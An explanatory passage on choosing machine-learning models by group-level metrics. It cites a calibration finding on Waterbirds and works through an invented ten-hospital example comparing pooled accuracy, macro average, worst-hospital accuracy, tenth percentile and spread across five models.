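Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to be better calibrated, although they also describe this relationship as a trade-off. They measured expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, and found that it correlated negatively with worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the error was 12.9 for ERM and 5.4 for LISA. Calibration error was nonetheless the worst score for selecting models in their comparison, because a model can be well calibrated and still inaccurate, as long as its confidence is low.

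### Five candidates at ten hospitals

The invented example below has one hospital with 1,100 validation scans and nine with 100 each. Seven of the smaller hospitals have the same accuracy, and the other two are hospitals I and J. Bold marks the winner on each score.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital (%) | 96 | 84 | 82 | 84 | 71 |
| Each of seven small hospitals (%) | 80 | 90 | 80 | 82 | 70 |
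| Hospital I (%) | 70 | 72 | 74 | 80 | 69 |
| Hospital J (%) | 60 | 50 | 72 | 40 | 68 |
| Pooled (%) | **87.3** | 83.8 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 70.4 |
| Macro average (%) | 78.6 | **83.6** | 78.8 | 77.8 | 69.8 |
| Worst hospital (%) | 60 | 50 | **72** | 40 | 68 |
| Tenth percentile (%) | 70 | 72 | 74 | **80** | 69 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 8.6 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 12.6 | **0.7** |

Model 1 has the highest pooled accuracy because of its accuracy at the large hospital, and model 2 has the highest macro average because of its accuracy at the seven small ones. Model 4 has the highest tenth percentile even though it is wrong on most of hospital J's scans, because with ten hospitals the tenth percentile is the second-lowest accuracy. Model 5 has the most uniform accuracy but is less accurate than model 3 at every hospital.

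Choosing model 3 instead of model 1 would prevent 12 errors at hospital J and four at hospital I, but cause 154 more at the large hospital. A developer who required at least 60% accuracy at every hospital, and then chose the highest pooled accuracy, would choose model 1. Raising the minimum to 70% would leave only model 3. But with 100 scans from hospital J, the standard error of model 3's accuracy there is 4.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be below 70%.
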